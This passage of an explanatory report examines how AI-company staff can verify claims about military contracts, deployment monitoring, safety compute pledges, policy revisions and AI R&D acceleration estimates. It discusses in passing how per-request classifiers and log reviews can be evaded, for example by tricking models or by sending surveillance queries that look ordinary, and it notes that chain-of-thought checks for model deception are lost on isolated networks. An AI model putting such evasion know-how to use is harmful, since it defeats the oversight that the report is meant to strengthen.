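### Who judges a breach, and what OpenAI could do

In practice, the Pentagon decides what is lawful and then acts. OpenAI can object only if it finds out, which depends on monitoring. Altman told staff at an all-hands meeting that "you do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman. She expects a formal dispute to take months or years, by which time the disputed use would be long over.

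Government contracts are typically harder for a contractor to leave than other contracts, which casts doubt on OpenAI's statement that, "as with any contract", it could terminate if the government violated the terms. Under the ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute typically has to keep performing and seek compensation afterwards, usually in money. The government can also end the contract for its own convenience, a right the contractor doesn't have.

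Those rules may not apply here. The Pentagon made its 2025 awards to AI companies as "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules. An other transaction has no default procedure for disputes, so a company can terminate only on the terms it negotiated. In March, Tillipman noted that OpenAI had not said which kind of agreement it had signed. The papers released in September present the February deal as an amendment to the 2025 award, so it is probably an other transaction too. If so, OpenAI may have a strong right to terminate or none at all. Employees can't look this up because the government's public spending database omits such agreements, according to Jack Poulson.

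Even a clear right to terminate is a crude remedy, because using it ends the whole service and does nothing about what has already happened. The government might also resist termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Anthropic's Claude if the company told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

### Why good lawyers disagreed

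*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post in which Bullock said the March wording "seems like a significant improvement" on surveillance. Bullock added that it did not address autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, also supported the new terms and said the original language had left too many questions open. Tillipman and Carson saw large gaps in the same two sentences of the contract.

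Much of this disagreement arises because the lawyers were answering different questions. Bullock asked whether the new text is better than the old, and it is. Tillipman and Carson asked what a determined government lawyer could do with the new text, and found that such a lawyer could do quite a lot. The second question is more important for an employee deciding whether to stay, because a contract matters most when the other side wants to escape it.

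None of them could be sure, because none had read the whole agreement. Bullock himself said it was impossible to know from the published section how firm the limits were. Alan Rozenshtein, the legal scholar who had questioned OpenAI's red lines, said that nobody can understand a contract without reading all of it. He explained that later clauses rarely cancel earlier ones but routinely weaken them through definitions and limits on remedies. But the blacked-out section on oversight might also give OpenAI stronger rights than any critic assumed.

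### Google's agreement

The Google deal shows how much a second clause can change the first. On 27 April 2026, Google amended an existing contract to allow classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Most of what we know about its terms comes from a report by The Information, relayed in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The table compares those terms with what OpenAI has published or said about its own.

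| Question | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| What may the Pentagon do? | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | May not direct them independently where other rules require human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
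| Who controls the filters? | OpenAI claims full discretion; clause unpublished | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Can the company veto a lawful operation? | No such right in the published text | No |

Google's sentence on surveillance and weapons may not secure the limits that Anthropic wanted, though it could appear to when read alone. In a contract, "should not" often expresses only a preference, while "shall not" normally creates a duty. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* also gives the limit as covering domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Grammatically, that last phrase could apply to both, which would permit domestic mass surveillance if a human supervised it properly.

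The veto clause removes most of the remaining protection, since it gives Google no right to control or block lawful operational decisions. If the Pentagon asks for looser filters, Google has to help. Based on these reports, Google's contract is clearly weaker than the one OpenAI describes. But this compares an unflattering leak with excerpts OpenAI chose to publish, and OpenAI's full contract could contain a similar clause.

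Google defended the deal in general terms. It told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to belong to a broad consortium of companies supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). It also called access to its commercial models, with industry-standard practices and terms, a responsible approach.

### Does the wording matter?

OpenAI argues more broadly that critics have put too much weight on the contract. The company also relies on cloud-only deployment, its safety stack, cleared staff and existing law. In the session Kahn covered, Mulligan said that usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything". She argued that Anthropic had depended on contractual limits because its classified models already ran with some safeguards reduced or removed. She conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying data, but said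 the Pentagon had accepted a ban on mass domestic surveillance as a condition of using the models.

Tillipman, one of the contract's sharpest critics, partly supports this argument. The abstract of Tillipman (2026) says that OpenAI's control over the cloud deployment may constrain the Pentagon more than the express restrictions Anthropic sought. A filter can stop a forbidden request as it arrives, instead of leaving the company to enforce a clause afterwards.

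Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, made the fullest case in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an essay he presented as his own opinion. He accepted that the contract mattered but thought people were spending too much effort parsing "legalese". He saw its main value as a shared understanding of what the Pentagon will and won't do with the models, and he was glad this understanding now covered the analysis of purchased data. He was even happier that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies were excluded for now, and said OpenAI's leaders had committed to announcing any change publicly.

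Barak also thought that safeguards suit this problem unusually well, because mass surveillance requires so many requests that even an imperfect safety stack can prevent it. He doubted that a cloud model would ever fly an armed drone, because such drones need to work when an enemy jams their communications. *All Lawful Use* disputes OpenAI's similar claim that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, arguing that an AI in a data centre could steer a weapon just as a human pilot steers a drone remotely. Barak thought the contract created the necessary conditions for success, but that it was too soon to know whether they were sufficient.

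Tom Smith, a commentator unaffiliated with the Pentagon or a major AI company, replied to Barak that he saw little reason to expect good faith from the Pentagon, which had just tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. He said a shared understanding is valuable, but people sign contracts to have a remedy if the other side doesn't honor it. As an example, he said he was very glad to have a lease when his landlord didn't fix a broken dishwasher as agreed.

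Smith argued that vague wording would hurt OpenAI more than the Pentagon. If OpenAI ended the contract and a court then found that the Pentagon hadn't breached it, OpenAI could owe enormous damages. A 50% chance of losing, or even a 20% chance, might deter it from leaving. The Pentagon therefore only has to keep the meaning of "intentionally" uncertain enough that OpenAI stays, even if it never wins the argument over what the word means.

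He also doubted that technical safeguards would be enough without legal ones. If the contract does not forbid it, the Pentagon may lawfully try to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards, and OpenAI might never find out. Barak agreed that the contract's wording would matter in court, but he thought a case was very unlikely to get there. If the government did attempt mass surveillance, he thought a lawsuit would be a good way to expose it. He added that tricking a model once is much easier than doing it at scale without being noticed.

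Barak is right that no wording can detect a violation on a classified network, but the safeguards he prefers also depend on the contract. If the Pentagon can insist that OpenAI remove any classifier that blocks a lawful request, the safety stack protects Americans only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it. The clause giving OpenAI control of its filters may therefore be the most important in the agreement, and OpenAI has published none of the clause's wording.

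### Having someone read the whole contract

Smith asked Barak whether he had read the full contract himself. Smith thought arguing over individual words mattered less than letting an outside party, or at least many employees, read the whole contract. Nolan reported that some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers, and those lawyers could be the outside party.

The lawyers would not need to reveal any of the text. Staff and management could agree on the questions beforehand, and the lawyers could answer each one in writing:

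- Does any definition, exception or other clause weaken the published limits?
- Does the contract adopt the cited laws and policies as they stood on a fixed date?
- May OpenAI's filters block a lawful use, and can the Pentagon demand changes to them?
- Which clause excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, and does it also cover intelligence staff elsewhere in the department?
- Who decides whether a breach has occurred, and may OpenAI suspend service in the meantime?
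- On what grounds may OpenAI terminate, and what would it owe if a court disagreed?

Clear answers would resolve most of the disputes described above. Staff would learn whether Mulligan's account of frozen laws is correct and whether a contractual right backs Altman's safety stack. They would not learn how the Pentagon uses the models or how its lawyers privately interpret the terms. On a word like "intentionally", a reviewer might only be able to say that a court could rule either way. That would still be worth knowing, because management has expressed much more confidence.

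The reviewer's independence depends partly on who the client is. If OpenAI hires the lawyer, the lawyer owes duties to OpenAI, and the company could use legal privilege to withhold an unwelcome opinion. Staff would need a written promise in advance that they will receive the answers in full. If employees hire the lawyer, privilege protects their conversations with the lawyer, but the company still has to agree to share the contract, and it would reasonably want a confidentiality agreement first.

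Secrecy is a harder obstacle, though perhaps not as hard as OpenAI has implied. According to Kahn, the company has said that government rules bar it from publishing the entire contract because it concerns a classified system. But showing the contract to one lawyer with a security clearance is very different from publishing it. The Pentagon has since released redacted contract papers, so people without clearance can see at least some of the material. The government would have to approve the reviewer's access to any classified part.

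The Pentagon might also have to consent to sharing terms that are confidential but not classified. OpenAI was in a good position to ask, because it had negotiated new surveillance wording within days of signing. Employees would learn little about their managers' honesty from a Pentagon refusal, but they would have more reason for suspicion if management declined even to ask.

Letting a large group of employees read the contract would avoid some of the problems with a single reviewer, because management could not easily pick a sympathetic reader and engineers might notice that a technical term doesn't cover how the Pentagon will use the system. But most employees are not lawyers, many lack clearances, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. A workable compromise would be to have the contract reviewed by a cleared outside lawyer and a few employees chosen by their colleagues, with the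 employees reading whatever the rules allow.

No public report shows that OpenAI has arranged either kind of review. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, but OpenAI did not give the outlet the full contract.

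## Checking how a model is used after it is sold

Even if a lawyer had read OpenAI's whole Pentagon contract and found every red line firm, staff would still not know whether the Pentagon was keeping to them. To find out, someone at OpenAI would have to observe how officers use the models. Whether that is possible depends mostly on whose computers run the models and who keeps the records.

### What the provider can see

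An AI company can best see how its model is used when it runs the model in its own cloud and keeps logs. Every request then reaches the company's data centre, and the company can store it with the model's answer, the account that sent it and the score from any classifier (a program that estimates whether a request belongs to a forbidden category). Investigators can read a suspicious exchange and compare it with the same customer's earlier ones. Most employees can't do this, because companies restrict access to customer data for good reasons.

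Under zero data retention, the same classifiers can still run and block requests as they arrive, since the company's computers have to process a request to answer it. But if a newspaper reports in June that a customer misused the model in March, investigators can check the bills and perhaps a count of blocked requests, not what the customer asked.

A government cloud may have no connection to the provider. Filters can still run inside it, but the alerts and logs stay there. If the model runs on the customer's own machines, the provider normally learns only what the customer chooses to report. The table shows what each arrangement usually allows, though terms vary.

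| Arrangement | What the provider can observe | Employees who could see evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud, with logs | Requests, answers, accounts and alerts, for as long as it keeps them | Abuse investigators, security staff, and engineers fixing faults for that customer |
| Provider's cloud, zero data retention | Each request during processing; afterwards, at most bills, volumes and counts of alerts | Classifier engineers and account managers, but only through totals |
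| Government cloud cut off from the provider | Nothing from outside; inside, whatever the government permits | Cleared staff whom the government admits to that system |
| Customer's own machines | Nothing, unless the customer reports back | Engineers working on the customer's site, for the systems they work on |

Even full logs cover only what passes through the model. If an officer asks for a summary of a file, the log contains the file and the summary, but not what the officer does next.

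A provider's logs also miss customers who reach its models through another company. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, OpenAI employees revealed that the Pentagon had used the company's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud while OpenAI still barred military use. Microsoft had a licence to the technology and its own policies. An OpenAI investigator searching the company's own logs for military customers could have found none and wrongly concluded that the military wasn't using its models. Anyone checking who uses a model therefore needs to ask about resellers too.

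### What "API access" means on an isolated network

Anthropic said in a court filing that it lacks visibility into classified deployments, a situation something like the last two rows of the table. Anthropic added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, Axios reported. Such testing gives the Pentagon some assurance about Anthropic, but it doesn't help Anthropic check how the Pentagon uses the models.

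Google described its Pentagon deal as providing API access to its commercial models. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Alexander Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the deal, argues that the phrase misleads people into imagining that requests travel to Google, which can scan them for misuse. Turner thinks it would be crazy for a commander to send Google mission details in readable form, and points out that the rules for classified computing require isolation from commercial clouds. He guesses that Google installs servers inside a secure government network and the military's software sends its requests to those. If so, Google's description would be true, but the company would not receive any of the requests.

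Turner inferred this and doesn't claim to have seen the system. Google's description also mentioned access on Google infrastructure, which is compatible with other designs, and Google employees with security clearances could help run an isolated data centre. But he is right that staff can't tell from the phrase "API access" who can read the requests.

Turner also worries about misbehaviour by the model itself. Developers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If nobody at Google can see the chain of thought on a classified network, that check won't happen unless the military trains its own people to do it. An employee who hears that "our deployed models are monitored" should ask whether this includes the ones on networks the company can't access.

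### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its red lines?

OpenAI said that its deployment architecture "will enable" it to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, "including running and updating classifiers". The classified deployment had not started, so OpenAI was predicting what it would be able to observe.

It gave few details. "Cloud-only" means OpenAI won't put models on drones or other devices in the field, but it doesn't establish who operates the cloud, whether anyone keeps logs or who may read them. Tom Smith, the commentator who questioned Barak about the contract, assumed the Pentagon would have zero data retention. Barak replied that this was a real difficulty, but one OpenAI already faces when guarding against biological and cyber attacks.

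How easily a lab can check also depends on the red line. OpenAI can easily check that it hasn't handed over a model to run inside a weapon, because its own staff would have to hand it over. But that check is enough to rule out use in weapons only if a model in a data centre can't steer a weapon remotely, which *All Lawful Use* disputes.

OpenAI's third red line bars high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. Suppose a log contains a request to rank 400 people by the risk they pose. The decision is arguably not automated if an official investigates each person before acting, but it is if the official approves the whole list in a minute. The log would be identical in both cases. To verify that this red line is being followed, OpenAI would need to know about the Pentagon's procedures as well as its queries.

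Domestic surveillance is even harder to check for, because the same analysis can be permitted or forbidden depending on whose data is analyzed and why. OpenAI cites classifiers, cleared researchers and engineers placed with the customer as ways to tell the difference.

**Classifiers** can stop requests that are openly forbidden and count how often people try. An absence of alerts is weaker evidence, since the classifier may have missed the misuse. Engineers normally improve a classifier by studying real cases it got wrong, so "updating classifiers" requires some information from the deployment. Before the deal, a source said OpenAI wanted to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from real-world use, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. On a classified network, the government would have to let that information out or let cleared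 engineers update the classifiers inside.

**Cleared researchers** can see classified use, but only where the government admits them. The same source told Axios that OpenAI wanted cleared researchers who could track how the military was using the technology. In its announcement, OpenAI promised only that they would be "in the loop" and help improve systems over time. That could mean reading logs every day or attending a briefing once a quarter. A researcher's statement that they have seen no violations is much stronger evidence if they read a random sample of queries each week than if they see only what the Pentagon brings to a meeting. Colleagues can ask what kind of access the researcher has, and the government may allow an answer even if the queries are secret.

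**Engineers placed with the customer** learn a lot about the systems they help build. They can often infer a system's purpose from technical facts such as the file type, the number of records and how long the customer wants to keep them. But they may never hear about a system that the customer builds without them. Tom Smith thought that if officials set out to get around the safeguards, they wouldn't tell OpenAI's engineers.

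"Independently" is the hardest part of OpenAI's claim to meet. If the Pentagon decides which logs OpenAI's staff may open and what they may report, OpenAI can check only what the Pentagon allows. Such checks could still catch careless misuse by a junior officer, but they would be much less likely to catch a programme that senior officials wanted to hide. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, expected "layers of opacity" in design and policy to severely limit what anyone can learn about military AI. "It's black boxes all the way down," she said, according to TechRadar. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who supported the amended contract, said in the same report that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

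An employee could restate OpenAI's claim to say that at least one named OpenAI team can read a random sample of the Pentagon's queries, without asking the Pentagon which ones, and can report a suspected breach to OpenAI's leadership. Management could confirm or deny this without revealing any queries.

### When every query looks ordinary

Barak defended the safety stack by arguing that mass surveillance takes so many requests that even imperfect safeguards would catch it. One reader replied that tricking the model was the lesser problem, because surveillance might be indistinguishable from innocent use. For example, a supply officer looking for missing radios might ask a model to match two tables by device number and list the devices in both. An analyst might send the same request to find everyone who attended two protests. Without context, both requests are ordinary data analysis, so the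 analyst doesn't need to trick the model.

Barak's essay illustrates the difficulty by imagining that AI agents replace the staff of the US tax agency, whose leaders then order audits of their political enemies. Each agent might behave well without knowing that someone had picked its target for political reasons. A human auditor could learn that from the news, but an agent has only the information in its task. A classifier that scores one request at a time has the same limitation.

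The reader accepted that large-scale patterns might reveal surveillance, but thought detecting them would be quite different from spotting a request about a bioweapon, and hard to attempt for the first time in a classified setting without retained data. Barak agreed that it would need different methods, but thought the same general process of measuring a risk and building safeguards against it would still apply. He said legitimate and illegitimate work might be harder to tell apart at the intelligence agencies, which the deal excludes for now. The reader then asked how likely OpenAI would be to stop the Pentagon if the Pentagon did plan lawful mass surveillance in bad faith, and thought even 50% would be very optimistic.

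Some arithmetic helps to show what each side is relying on. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is prohibited, and a cleared reviewer reads queries chosen at random and recognises every prohibited one. The chance that any given query is innocent is 0.9999, so the chance that 1,000 of them all are is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90%. The reviewer has only about a 10% chance of finding a violation. The general formula is:

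chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share prohibited × share recognised)^(number read)

To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 queries. At a minute each, that is 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If the reviewer recognises only one prohibited query in ten, the number rises to about 300,000, which would take two and a half years.

A clean sample of 30,000 queries wouldn't prove that there was no misuse. On a system that handles 10 million queries a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1,000 prohibited queries a month. If the true rate were half that, a sample of 30,000 would contain no prohibited queries about 22% of the time. The formula also assumes that the sample is drawn from all queries. If all the prohibited queries come from one office, and the Pentagon leaves that office's logs out, reading more of the other logs won't find them.

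Barak's argument looks convincing when prohibited use is common and recognisable. If 1 query in 100 belonged to a surveillance programme, a reviewer who could recognise those queries would need to read only about 300 to be fairly sure of finding one. If the queries looked so ordinary that reviewers recognised only 1 in 1,000 of them, they would be back to reading 300,000. If they recognised none, no sample would be large enough. So the disagreement is mostly about how recognisable the queries are, and scale alone doesn't resolve it.

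Classifiers can greatly reduce the number of queries a reviewer has to read. If 1 query in 10,000 is prohibited, and a classifier flags 1% of all queries and catches half of the prohibited ones, about 1 flagged query in 200 would be prohibited. A reviewer would then need to read about 600 flagged queries for a 95% chance of finding a prohibited one. Most flags would be false alarms, so someone would still have to read them. Reading a random sample of unflagged queries would also be wise, in case the classifier detects the wrong thing.

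Reviewers can also look for patterns across queries. They can notice that one office has sent the same request about 50,000 different people without understanding any single request. This is probably the best version of Barak's answer, because here the scale of the surveillance does make it easier to find. But it requires records that connect queries over days or weeks, and zero data retention removes most of them. OpenAI mentioned classifiers in its announcement but not logs, so an employee who finds Barak persuasive should ask whether such records exist and who searches them.

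### How Microsoft missed it the first time

Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense. In 2025, Microsoft employees and others raised concerns about reports that the Israeli military was using these services to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI to target or harm people in the conflict. It said it had also found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

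Microsoft said in the same statement that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it couldn't see the ministry's work on other companies' government clouds. This left large gaps in the reviews, which covered neither kind of use.

In August, however, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's own cloud, in a customised, separate area of Azure. They relied on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July, equivalent to about 200 million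 hours of audio, though the reporters couldn't tell how much belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

Microsoft replied that it had never known of any such surveillance and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". Six weeks later the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions.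 It seems to have gone further in private, telling Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service, according to sources cited in *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025).

Microsoft reached this result without opening any of the ministry's files. Brad Smith said that the review used only the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. He said the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information the company couldn't access. When Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026, its factual findings had not changed, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that neither its lawyers nor their technical consultants had looked at customer content. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation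 into Israel's military use* (2026) noted that this left open exactly what the military had stored and how it had used it.

The company presumably held many of these business records in May, when it found nothing, but it lacked a precise allegation to check. It is very hard to tell from invoices and emails whether anyone has used the company's technology to harm people. It is much easier to tell whether this unit is storing a huge volume of audio in the Netherlands, because storage bills and project messages would look different if it were.

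The first review also depended on employees telling the truth about what they knew. A team of Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200 to build the system, and one internal document described the contact as daily. The Guardian reported, in a passage Hasnain reproduces in *'A million calls an hour'*, that documents suggest the engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some staff in Israel, including former members of the unit, appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's people weren't supposed to be told exactly what the files were, "but you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

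Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*, reported fears that staff had concealed information when questioned for the first review. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after global management investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder, citing Globes, reported that one issue in the investigation was whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters. These reports don't prove that anyone lied, but loyalties or legal duties may have discouraged staff close to the customer from explaining what they knew. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, reported that Microsoft has since promised to change how it oversees employees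 who hold security clearances from foreign governments.

Other employees had protested publicly. One engineer interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, in May 2025, and Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reported that the company had fired five people in connection with the protests. The protesters kept attention on the contracts, and Microsoft named employees' concerns as a reason for its first review. But the protests alone don't seem to have produced the finding, which took specific facts from people who knew the system and an investigation with access to the company's records.

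The surveillance may have continued after Microsoft ended the services. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, where Microsoft would have no records of it.

Employees at an AI company could ask for a review of similar records that show how much a customer uses, which products and regions it pays for, and what its support requests and project messages are about. A reviewer can read these without opening the customer's queries, and some, such as invoices, should exist even when the model runs on a network the company can't see.

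## Checking decisions about testing, resources and release

Staff can check claims about their own company's decisions more easily than claims about its customers, because they do much of the work involved. Researchers apply for computing power, evaluators run tests and engineers prepare launches, so even without seeing board papers they can notice that promised chips never arrived or that a launch went ahead before a test had finished. It is harder to tell whether a discrepancy is a broken promise, because plans, rules and measurements also change for ordinary reasons.

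### Did the promised resources arrive?

In July 2023 OpenAI created a superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

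Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, and that leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips even though its total never came close to 20%. Lazzaro (2024) repeated the first finding in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. In 2026 The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

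Team members could see the shortfall because they made the requests, received the refusals and knew which chips they were using. A researcher working on image generation would have known only her own team's allocation and OpenAI's public statements. Calculating the exact share also requires the company's total compute, which few people outside infrastructure, finance and senior management are likely to know. But with a gap this large, a rough total is enough. Even if the team had overestimated OpenAI's total by a factor of two, its true share would have been 2% to 4%, still far below 20%.

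An employee outside the team can therefore ask someone on it how much computing power the team used last quarter, and whether anyone refused a request. The answer is first-hand evidence, unlike most managers' assurances about the budget.

Whether the shortfall broke OpenAI's pledge depends on how the pledge is read, because its wording was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The most natural reading is that 20,000 of them would work on superalignment throughout the four years. On a much weaker reading, the team would get a fifth of what those chips can do in one year, to use over four years, an average of only 5,000 chips. If the company's fleet then doubled, the team's share should have been 10% on the natural reading and 2.5% on the weak one. The reported 1% to 2% would satisfy even the weak reading only if the fleet had grown to between 250,000 and 500,000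 chips in less than a year.

OpenAI might also have planned to deliver most of the computing power in the later years. If so, there should be a schedule written before the complaints began, and the team's allocation should have been rising in line with it. The pledge looks broken if leaders refused requests without citing a schedule, then closed the team without giving the computing power it was still owed to others working on the same problem. Kahn reported the refusals, OpenAI did close the team, and no schedule has become public. The available evidence therefore suggests a breach, though OpenAI's internal usage accounts could show otherwise.

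By using old hardware, a company can give a safety team the promised share of its chips but a smaller share of its computing power. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team whose old chips make up 2% of an otherwise new stock has less than 1% of the capacity. A company can also loosen its definition of safety work. Tech Brew reported that Altman told The New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". "Safety-adjacent" is so vague that a promise to spend 20% on such work would be nearly impossible to break.

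### Has the wording changed?

Anyone with a web browser can compare two versions of a public commitment, because internet archives keep old copies of company pages.

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. In February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. In the new version, Google promises appropriate human oversight and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

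Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things.

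Hassabis later said that nothing about the principles had changed. That is false of the text, since the old version ruled out weapons and the new one doesn't. He may have meant that Google's values were the same, which nobody can test by comparing documents, or that nothing had changed since February 2025. An employee could check whether anything changed by asking if Google would have turned down a particular project under the 2018 list, and if it would turn it down now.

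Google's 2018 list of banned uses might not have stopped its classified deal with the Pentagon. The list banned technology whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people, and Google could have argued that this doesn't describe a general-purpose model, even if an officer uses it to help choose targets. The ban on surveillance that violates international norms would probably have been harder to get around. Even if the list hadn't stopped the deal, it would have given staff a specific sentence to hold management to.

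In the first version of its safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. TIME reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

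Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company alone made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also doubted that a company could build some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. These reasons may be good, but they were fairly foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had competitors.

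Neither company broke a promise merely by replacing it openly. A company revises a promise honestly if it dates and explains the change, applies it only to later decisions, and has people describe it who will admit what was removed. On the most obvious reading of his statement, Hassabis does not admit this.

An employee looking for a breach needs the dates of the decision, the rule change and the announcement. Suppose a company started a training run on 1 February that its rules prohibited, then changed the rules on 24 February. The run broke the rules for 23 days, even if the current rules allow it. If the company had changed the rules on 31 January, it would have broken nothing. But staff would have learned that the company will change a rule when it prohibits something the company wants to do, and they should trust its remaining rules less.

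Companies sometimes publish lists of changes to their policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a list is a good place to start, but the company chooses what goes in it, so it's worth comparing the full texts as well.

### Does the published report match the internal results?

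The new threshold for automated AI research became important within months. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

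In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It showed a fuller private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

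METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

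The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. If they had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, for example, the ratio would be 1.9. The result depends quite heavily on how one does the analysis:

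| Analysis | Recent rate of progress ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. These findings cover only well-specified tasks, which summaries can easily leave out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for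 example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Readers outside Anthropic can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

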